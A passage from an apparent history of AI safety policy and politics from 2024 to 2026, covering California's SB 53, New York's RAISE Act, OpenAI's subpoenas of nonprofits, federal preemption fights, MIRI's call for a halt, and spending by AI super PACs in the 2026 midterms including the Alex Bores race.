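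New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, that June. Its sponsors were Assembly member Alex Bores, who soon began running for Congress, and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after they agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that she secured weaker reporting requirements and smaller penalties.

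| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | As in SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
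| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Time limit for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| New protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

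The final laws in both states kept disclosure requirements but dropped every provision that could have stopped a model's release. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. This turns the promise that companies made at Seoul into a legal duty, but each company still writes its own framework and may revise it if it publishes its reasons. A developer that had spent $200 million on computing power for a model would have risked a $20 million penalty for a first violation of SB 1047, but risks only $1 million under SB 53. The EU can fine even a company with $500 million in revenue, California's threshold for a large developer, up to €15 million.

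Newsom's stated reason for the veto does not explain why he signed the second bill, SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. He could argue that a crude threshold does less damage in a disclosure law, because a company covered by mistake only has to publish some documents. That distinction is fair, but it implies that in 2024 he probably objected more to what the bill made companies do than to how it chose them.

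Most advocates celebrated SB 53, though they could easily have called it a defeat. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy and Research* lists an October 2025 statement that hailed a "landmark moment for the AI safety movement". They had reason to be pleased, because no American law had dealt with catastrophic risk from frontier models before, and the incident reports could supply the evidence that Lieu had found missing. The industry could accept the result too. According to CNBC, Leading the Future, a super PAC with funding from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, supported the final RAISE Act while spending about $8 million against Bores, who had wanted a stronger version. By then many companies were focusing on persuading Congress to override state laws altogether.

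### OpenAI's subpoenas

While the legislature was debating SB 53, OpenAI began sending its critics subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or give evidence. At least seven nonprofits received one, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included Encode, FLI and the San Francisco Foundation, a community charity that had questioned OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional company.

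Encode's case became the best known. A sheriff's deputy came to the home of its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, while he was having dinner with his wife, and brought two subpoenas, one for Encode and one for Calvin himself (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). OpenAI wanted any documents about Musk's role in founding Encode and any messages between Encode and Musk or Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said none existed (thezvi, *OpenAI #15*). He said OpenAI also demanded his private messages about SB 53, and accused it of using the lawsuit to intimidate the bill's supporters.

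Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he said the subpoenas were part of the company's legal fight with Musk. Encode had sided with Musk in that case, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind its critics. He said using a sheriff's deputy was normal procedure. He also said OpenAI had never opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to make it fit with other standards.

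His explanation covers part of what happened. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Musk had given FLI millions of dollars in 2015, so it was legitimate to ask either group about Musk's money. It is harder to see how private messages about a state bill could show who controlled OpenAI. OpenAI also subpoenaed The Midas Project, a watchdog with a single employee, Tyler Johnston. Johnston said it had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and that OpenAI could have found this out by asking. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the affair "doesn't seem great".

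No published evidence settles whether OpenAI meant to frighten anyone, but the subpoenas harmed small organisations either way. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that the subpoena reached Johnston through his roommate one evening in August. Johnston said in *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* that insurers later refused to cover the Midas Project because of news about the subpoena. Newsom signed SB 53 despite the subpoenas, less than two weeks before Calvin told his story publicly.

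## 2024 and 2025: governments cool and campaigners turn to the public

Donald Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Companies no longer had to tell the federal government about their largest training runs or their safety test results, a requirement that had lasted less than 15 months. California and New York were still working on their laws, but national governments were losing the interest in safety they had shown at Bletchley Park.

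Three days later Trump signed a replacement order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of "America's global AI dominance". If an agency couldn't undo a rule immediately, it had to offer every exemption the rule allowed. The White House complained in *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) that Biden had imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control" and threatened America's technological lead. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model close to the best American ones, which made the complaint about America's lead more persuasive.

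The administration kept more of the safety agenda than its language suggested. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for government testing of frontier models for national security risks and for research into understanding and controlling AI systems. It presented both as ways to win the AI race.

### The Paris summit

France held the third global summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, compared with about 100 people at the Bletchley summit. President Emmanuel Macron wanted investment, and France announced commitments of more than €109 billion, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*.

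The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the other leaders that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents". He pointed to the EU's privacy law, which he said left small firms with endless compliance costs or the risk of huge fines. He also warned that accepting cheap technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", as quoted by DW.

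European leaders moved partly in the same direction. Macron favoured cutting red tape, though he still defended regulation, and Ursula von der Leyen added €50 billion to a €150 billion private investment plan. That week the European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on who should pay when AI causes harm.

Sixty-one countries and regional bodies, including China, signed the final statement, which was mostly about access to AI, jobs and the environment. The United States and Britain refused, "apparently for contrary reasons", as the Law Gazette put it. The Americans reportedly disliked the references to diversity, the environment and multilateral governance. The British government said the text was unclear about global governance and avoided "harder questions" about national security.

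FLI had also urged countries not to sign, because it considered the text vague and unambitious. Britain's stated objection was therefore close to FLI's, and RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggested that Britain might be defending what it had started at Bletchley. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it would help them work with American partners, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied following Washington. The refusal alone fits either RUSI's or UKAI's reading, but the government's treatment of its own AI bill over the following months fits UKAI's better.

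Much of the safety community's activity in Paris took place at about 100 side events, some on loss of control. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". Some European officials told CSIS they were thinking of asking for the summits to end.

### Britain's missing bill

Labour won the 2024 British election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year. When the Paris summit met, the law firm Pinsent Masons still listed safeguards in law for these models among the government's pledges.

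Later that month *The Guardian* reported that ministers had postponed the bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared that new rules would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the newspaper reported that the bill would be delayed again, to 2026 at the earliest, because Kyle now wanted a larger bill that also covered copyright.

The economic argument was easier to understand than the choice of a larger bill. Britain's economy was growing slowly, and ministers hoped AI companies would build data centres there. But the original proposal would have covered only a few developers, most of them American, and much of it would have made their existing promises legally binding. A bill that also covered copyright was bound to draw more opposition. In October 2026 ministers were still seeking powers to inspect AI companies, this time through a clause in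 a cybersecurity bill.

### The charge of regulatory capture

American officials had another reason to distrust the safety community. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (regulatory capture means that companies bend rules to suit themselves). *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he held the company "principally responsible" for a wave of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

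A month later Sacks extended the charge to the whole community. He blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex", the journalist Eva Roytburg reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). The figure came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. As evidence that the money had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

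Weiss-Blatt was right that a few donors dominated the field. But her total covered all work to study or reduce existential risk, including technical research, so it doesn't measure spending on publicity. The poll can't show that the money changed anyone's mind, because China and the United States differ in too many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the dangers these donors pay groups to study.

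The charge against Anthropic deserves more attention because the company has a commercial stake in regulation. But the main duties in SB 53, the California law it had endorsed, apply only to very large companies, so start-ups had little to fear from them. Sacks's complaint would apply better to a general licensing law. He kept up the argument, and Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 he was warning that pessimism about AI could make America lose the race.

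### The fight over state AI laws

Without federal rules, the states were the community's best remaining route to binding American law. In May 2025 House Republicans added a provision to Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed the idea in 2024. Supporters of overriding state laws said that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies in competing with China. The House offered no federal rules to replace the state ones.

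A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule excludes provisions that are not mainly about money. To keep the moratorium in the bill, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tied it to federal grants for broadband and AI infrastructure. He intended the condition to apply to $500 million of new money, but opponents warned that states with AI laws could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme, according to Axios (2025). The possible loss gave governors a financial reason to oppose the moratorium.

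Opposition to the moratorium was broad. Inside Privacy counted 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reported that Demand Progress, a technology policy group, had organised more than 140 civil society groups against it, and that the advocacy arm of the conservative Heritage Foundation also opposed it. So did the Teamsters union, the civil rights group NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals, according to The Markup (2025). Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who blames a chatbot for her son's suicide, wrote to senators that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability".

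The outcome depended on Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. She first agreed with Cruz on a five-year pause with exceptions for child safety laws and for her state's ELVIS Act, which protects singers from AI copies of their voices. But critics noticed that even the exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal on the evening of 30 June and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to delete the whole provision. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. the next day.

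The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. If every Democrat voted to delete the provision, only four Republicans had to join them. After Blackburn withdrew her support, the remaining supporters had little reason to vote publicly for a provision that was going to fail, and even Cruz voted to delete it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes Jim Steyer of the children's group Common Sense Media as saying that hours earlier the moratorium had looked as though it might survive.

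### What the safety groups can claim

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington group that works on catastrophic risk and consumer protection, has the best claim to credit for the Senate's vote against the AI law moratorium. It helped to organise over 130 advocacy groups and 260 state legislators, gathered more than 25,000 petitions and held a press conference for Republican state lawmakers, according to MacKenzie in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*. This is ARI's own account, and its list of groups probably overlaps with Demand Progress's.

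Other accounts of the defeat did not mention the safety community. The Associated Press credited a campaign by conservatives, including the activist Mike Davis, who appeared on Steve Bannon's show and texted Trump. Thierer gave his explanation in the R Street Institute's *How a GOP rift doomed a ban on state AI laws*.

| Who | Their explanation |
|---|---|
| Adam Thierer, who proposed the moratorium | Many Republicans' hostility to Big Tech |
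| Ted Cruz, its sponsor in the Senate | China, California's governor, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups |
| Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Republican governor of Arkansas | Blackburn's leadership and Republican governors |
| Brad Carson, president of ARI | The moratorium threatened too many laws that mattered to voters |

Even Carson named laws about children, artists and consumers, not extinction. The safety groups supplied organisers and contacts, but not the winning argument or the politicians who made it. Their help probably mattered, since the contest was close until the last night, though the coalition might have won without them.

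Later in the year House leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. More than 290 state legislators objected, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, as did unions, faith leaders and whistleblowers. On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it (Bloomberg's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025)). Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) called this the White House's second major defeat of the year on AI policy. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* blamed the industry for again asking states to give up their laws without accepting a serious federal standard in return.

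### Trump's order on state laws

Trump then acted alone. His order of 11 December 2025, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set out several ways to put pressure on the states:

1. Within 30 days the attorney general had to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance for regulating commerce beyond the state's borders.
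2. Within 90 days the commerce secretary had to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
3. States on the list would lose some broadband money, as far as federal law allowed, and agencies could consider similar conditions for other grants.
4. The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
5. Sacks and the president's science adviser had to draft a bill for Congress to override state laws.

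A president can't repeal a state law, so the order's force depended on judges, Congress and how much states wanted the money. The order also damaged the safety community's position by requiring the draft bill to exempt state laws on child safety, data centres and a state's own use of AI. These exemptions protected some of the laws that had brought allies into the coalition, but not California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. If the allies had been satisfied with these exemptions, the safety groups would have had to defend those two laws nearly alone.

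In March 2026, 50 Republican state lawmakers signed a letter protesting the pressure on their states. One signatory, Thad Claggett of Ohio, was working on a bill to deny AI legal personhood. He told Axios that he would contact the White House only when the bill was ready (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026).

### MIRI asks for a halt

While other groups were defending state laws, MIRI had concluded that no such law would be enough. It had made a fundamental change of position before. Its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that belief, and by about 2003 MIRI was working on how to make such AI safe. In 2020 its leaders judged that the research programme they had started in 2017 had largely failed.

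By 2023, MIRI's leaders believed that safety research everywhere was moving too slowly, and that extinction was extremely likely unless governments stopped frontier development. They saw some hope in the fact that ordinary readers had taken Yudkowsky's article in *Time* seriously, and that Chuck Schumer had opened his Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. MIRI therefore put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, reversing the priorities Yudkowsky had defended in 2013. Its leaders thought the new plan was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to succeed than any alternative.

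One colleague disagreed publicly, arguing that MIRI's advantage still lay in research and that officials needed technical work on safety standards more than philosophical arguments. The change was also a financial risk. MIRI expected to finish 2024 with $16 million, enough for just over two years, but did not know whether donors who had funded its mathematical research would also fund political work.

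What MIRI wants is set out in detail by Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. A "Halt" would be a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI, lasting until researchers could justify their confidence that it was safe to continue. That might take decades. Before then, governments would build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical tools needed to impose a halt when they chose to. They would have to find and monitor the specialised chips used to train AI, protect trained models from theft, and prepare for emergencies. Barnett and Scher compared this plan with three other possible futures:

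| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government races to build advanced AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of companies, much as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. The most doubtful is the low rating for risk of war under a halt, because it assumes countries would keep the agreement. If one country secretly built a large data centre, the others would have to tolerate it or destroy it, and Yudkowsky had already proposed air strikes for that case. Barnett and Scher admit that a halt would be hard to carry out, would delay AI's benefits and is "not a complete strategy".

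MIRI's charity status also limits how it can pursue this goal. Under the 501(h) spending test, a charity with MIRI's projected 2024 spending of $5.6 million could spend about $430,000 on lobbying, including at most $107,500 on appeals to the public. The regulations for that test count a treaty as legislation once the president's representatives begin to negotiate it. A charity can therefore call for a treaty quite freely before negotiations begin, but the limits would apply once they did. In response, MIRI works with organisations whose legal forms give them more freedom to lobby.

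### A halt or smaller rules

Others in the community responded to governments' reduced interest by asking for less. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London recommended keeping up the public argument while looking for policies that governments already had reasons to want. Her examples were technologies that protect against AI risks, such as faster vaccine development; better monitoring of what AI can do; and preparation for a crisis such as an AI-assisted cyberattack on the power grid. She insisted that these policies must really serve the government's other goals, and that advocates should not disguise their own. Advocates could also draft stricter laws and keep them ready until an accident or a startling new model changed politicians' minds.

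The best argument for this approach is that governments adopt such measures. SB 53 became law a year after Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047. Monitoring and crisis plans would also be useful if superintelligence turned out to be decades away. But a halt needs the agreement of the United States and China, whose leaders both describe AI as a race, and officials may stop inviting advocates who demand one.

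People who want a halt reply that a rule can be easy to pass because it changes so little. No American law passed by the end of 2025 allowed a government to stop a company from training a dangerous model. If superintelligence would kill everyone by default, a published safety plan would not prevent that. What governments will accept can also change quickly, as it did between the 2016 White House report and the Bletchley Declaration. Advocates who ask only for what officials will accept today may leave those officials unaware of how worried the experts are.

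The choice between campaigning for a modest law and campaigning for a halt depends on how much each campaign could change, and seems not to depend on how large the danger is. Suppose a campaign for a modest law has a 50% chance of success and the law would remove 2% of the risk. On average, the campaign removes 1% of the risk. A campaign for a halt does equally well if it raises the chance of a halt by one percentage point and a halt would remove nearly all the risk. Both results hold whether the total risk is 5% or 95%. The size of the risk matters more for deciding whether a halt would be worth the delayed medicines and lost growth. The two campaigns are hard to compare in practice because nobody knows how to measure a one-point change in the chance of a treaty.

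The two sides could work together for some time. An off switch requires governments to monitor computing power and plan for emergencies, and Whittlestone also wants better monitoring and crisis planning. The two sides would disagree when a government had to decide whether to use the switch.

### Taking the case to the public

PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in May 2023, wants a treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to make them safe. In June 2025 its supporters protested outside Google DeepMind's London office. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring without publishing a full safety report with it, which PauseAI considered a breach of the promises made at Seoul. In August, 60 British legislators signed an open letter from PauseAI making the same complaint. Google said it was keeping its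 commitments. In September, other activists held hunger strikes outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London.

ControlAI, a London campaign group, relies more on private meetings, in which its staff brief legislators one by one and then ask them to sign a public statement. The statement warns that superintelligent AI would threaten national and global security, and calls on the British government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and Jonathan Berry, Britain's first AI minister.

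That was a considerable achievement for a small group, but the two Houses of Parliament have more than 1,400 members, so the signatories were at most about 7% of them. Many sat in the House of Lords, which can delay most bills but rarely defeat them. The legislators also signed up to less than the campaigners want. ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence, but its signatories backed regulation, and PauseAI wants a pause, but its signatories backed existing company promises. Their support is good evidence that politicians will sign a warning about superintelligence, but much weaker evidence that they would vote to stop anyone from building it.

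Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the full case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that engineers grow modern AI through training rather than designing it piece by piece, so nobody can choose its goals exactly. They also argue that a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would have no reason to keep humans alive and would be able to defeat them. They call for an international ban and suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. This limit is very low, since companies train frontier models on many thousands of such chips, but Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to leave a margin for more efficient training methods.

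The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, praised it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI work, recommended it, though he remained sceptical that AI would cause extinction. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, found its main arguments weak. Critics most often objected that developers might learn to control AI gradually, correcting mistakes in weaker systems before anyone built a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that methods that work on weak systems may fail on the first one strong enough to resist correction, and that nobody would get a second try.

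In October FLI published a shorter text for a wider public, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year. Unlike the 2023 extinction statement, it called for something that would have required the leading companies to change their plans, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

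FLI also released a survey in which 64% of American adults said that superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe, or should never be built. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. Respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, and many had probably not thought about the question before. The results suggest that voters would put up little resistance to a politician who called for limits, but they don't suggest that many would choose a candidate for that reason.

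This public attention came too late for the Center for AI Policy, which had drafted the Responsible AI Act and asked Congress for strict rules. By May 2025 it was running out of money, and its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed for donations. He complained that the field's funders paid for too much research and too little advocacy. The appeal failed, and the group closed later that year. Donors may have doubted that Congress would pass a strict federal law while it was debating whether to abolish the state ones. But the fight over the moratorium peaked within weeks of Green-Lowe's appeal, and experienced advocates in Washington were more useful in it than another research paper.

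## 2025 and 2026: money in American elections

In August 2025, while the Center for AI Policy was running out of money, AI executives and investors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by about $100 million. It campaigns for light regulation and for one national set of AI rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave the super PAC $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. A rival network, Public First, was formed a few months later to support candidates who wanted stricter rules. Many of its known donors belong to the AI safety community.

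### The example of crypto

Both sides had watched the cryptocurrency industry spend $130 million on the 2024 elections (White, 2026, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*). Most of it went through a super PAC network called Fairshake. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as collecting a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favour rules the industry dislikes, and rewarding friendly candidates in both parties. Fairshake's best-known target, Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, lost his seat in 2024, and the network said he was leaving "thanks to our efforts" (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Congress later passed a law on stablecoins, which are digital coins meant to hold a fixed value, and CNBC presents it as a result of Fairshake's campaign.

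A fund like this works partly as a threat. Leading the Future's first $100 million would have paid for about 12 campaigns as large as the one it later ran against Alex Bores in New York. All 435 House seats and about a third of Senate seats are up for election every two years, so most candidates would never face such an attack. But no candidate can know in advance whether they will be a target, so it is safest for all of them to say nothing about AI.

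Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, began giving to candidates because he did not want a repeat of 2024, when he thought crypto money had shaped most candidates' positions (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). Brad Carson, a founder of Public First, promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards" (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*).

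### Two networks and the Guardrails Alliance

Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma who also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, runs Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Both networks have one arm for each party:

| | Nonprofit that need not name donors | Lead super PAC | Democratic arm | Republican arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry side | Build American AI | Leading the Future | Think Big | American Mission |
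| Safety side | Public First Action | Public First | Jobs and Democracy | Defending Our Values |

On the industry side, donors give to the super PAC, which passes some of the money to the nonprofit. On the safety side, most donors give to the nonprofit, Public First Action, which passes money to the super PACs.

Democratic organisers founded the Guardrails Alliance, a separate organisation, in 2026. Tech workers support it, and it campaigns for workers' rights as well as AI safety rules. Its super PAC and 501(c)(4) group had together raised $11.7 million by October. Unlike Public First, it openly treats Republican leaders as the main obstacle, but it has also opposed some Democrats. Curi reports that other Democrats warned this could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI.

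Some donors worked outside all three organisations. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen set up You Can Push Back, a super PAC that mostly supports AI regulation. Meta put $45 million into one super PAC to fight state AI laws and $65 million into two more, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players*.

### From a donor to an advertisement

Suppose an AI researcher gives Public First Action a dollar in the spring of 2026, and the dollar helps pay for an advertisement for Bores.

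1. The researcher gives the dollar to Public First Action. As a 501(c)(4) group, it does not have to tell the public who gave it.
2. Public First Action passes the dollar to Jobs and Democracy, the Democratic super PAC. It transferred nearly $10 million this way between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.
3. Jobs and Democracy reports the gift to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes it. The donor in the filing is Public First Action.
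4. Jobs and Democracy buys the advertisement and reports how much it spent and on which candidate.

Disclosure therefore stops at Public First Action. A voter can follow the dollar back from the advertisement to the nonprofit but no further.

If the researcher had given directly to a super PAC, their name would be public. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave $1 million of his own money directly to the Public First super PAC in May 2026, which the group can spend for or against candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Five Anthropic employees gave about $2.2 million more, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

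On the industry side, it is easier to see where the money comes from. Andreessen's name is in Leading the Future's filings, which also show that it sent $20 million to American Mission. By late February, American Mission had spent about $747,000 on Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that this was nearly half of all the advertising for him in the primary. It is less clear where some of the money ends up. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Sledge's investigation, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. Voters learn little from a new company's name in a filing if nobody knows whom the company pays, and a watchdog group says that routing the money this way breaks the disclosure rules.

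Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many did not mention AI. Leading the Future's network praised Gober as a "MAGA warrior" in Texas and a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA". Public First's super PACs also adjusted their message about Trump to each audience. Such advertisements may be good campaigning, but a win based on them does not show that voters agreed with the candidate about AI.

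### Promised, received and spent

Press reports often mixed up three kinds of figure. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but its filings showed only $50.1 million received that year. Some of the difference was probably money that donors had promised but not yet given. Brockman later withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff, according to Curi.

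Koltai reads the filings as showing that the network did eventually receive $125 million, which is hard to reconcile with the group's other figures. Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by November and ended the campaign with just over $20 million, a total of a little over $70 million. In June, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* also put the super PAC's fundraising at just over $75 million. The super PAC itself therefore probably received about $75 million, though affiliated groups may have received more.

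The $80 million figure comes from Public First Action itself, and no public filing confirms it. It includes the first of Anthropic's two $20 million gifts but not the second, which would bring the total to about $100 million. Anthropic (2026) made the first gift in February to support transparency rules, chip export controls, and opposition to overriding state laws without a stronger federal standard. When it announced the second gift in July, Anthropic (2026) said neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) was therefore misleading.

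| Date | Group | Announced or promised | Received | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Leading the Future | About $100 million | – | – |
| December 2025 | Leading the Future | $125 million | $50.1 million | – |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action | – | $20 million, not for candidates | – |
| June 2026 | Public First Action | $80 million | Not public | $20 million |
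| July 2026 | Anthropic's second gift to Public First Action | $20 million, not for candidates | – | – |
| Mid-October 2026 | Safety groups and individual donors | – | – | $48 million |
| Late October 2026 | Public First's three super PACs | – | $24.3 million from Public First Action, plus direct gifts | More than $23.3 million on candidates |
| Early November 2026 | Leading the Future | – | Probably about $75 million | About $52 million, of which $40 million went to its two party arms |
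| Early November 2026 | All AI super PACs | – | – | $79 million on 68 seats in Congress |

The $48 million figure comes from a count Curi published in October. It covers donations by individual researchers as well as groups, and it seems to include everything the Guardrails Alliance had raised, some of which may not have been spent. The $79 million figure is more reliable because super PACs must report spending on candidates within days. The $23.3 million figure comes from the same kind of report, but Citation Needed's count leaves out later spending, so the final figure is higher.

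### Alex Bores

Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in October 2025. The district covers much of Manhattan and is safely Democratic, so the primary winner would almost certainly go to Congress. Leading the Future opposed him largely because he had wanted a stricter RAISE Act than the one the governor signed. It said in an early advertisement that laws like his would produce a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules.

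By 19 February 2026, the industry side had spent $1.1 million against him. Public First's Democratic arm then entered the race with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the vote on 23 June, the totals were far larger:

| Spending on Bores | Amount |
|---|---|
| Against him, by Leading the Future's network | $8.1 million |
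| For him, by Public First's network | $13.2 million |
| For him, by two other AI-focused groups | Nearly $6 million |
| Total | About $27 million |

The third figure is the nearly $19 million that the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) says three groups together spent for Bores, minus Public First's spending. Stan puts Public First's spending higher, at about $15 million, but Sledge's total of $21.3 million for the two main networks matches the lower number. On either count, Bores's AI-focused supporters spent more than twice as much as his AI-focused opponents.

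Bores finished a close second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The result fits very different accounts of what the money did. Bores may have lost because of the attacks. The attacks and his supporters' advertisements may have cancelled each other out, which would give the same count as if neither had any effect. Or the fight may have helped him by making a little-known state legislator famous, though not by enough to win. Michigan Public reported before the vote that the advertising seemed mainly to have raised his profile.

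Choosing between them would require knowing how Bores would have done without any AI money, and there were no similar races to compare. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that this was the only race so far in which both sides had fought each other. The district was also unusual, with the highest income per person in the country and a crowded field competing for an open seat.

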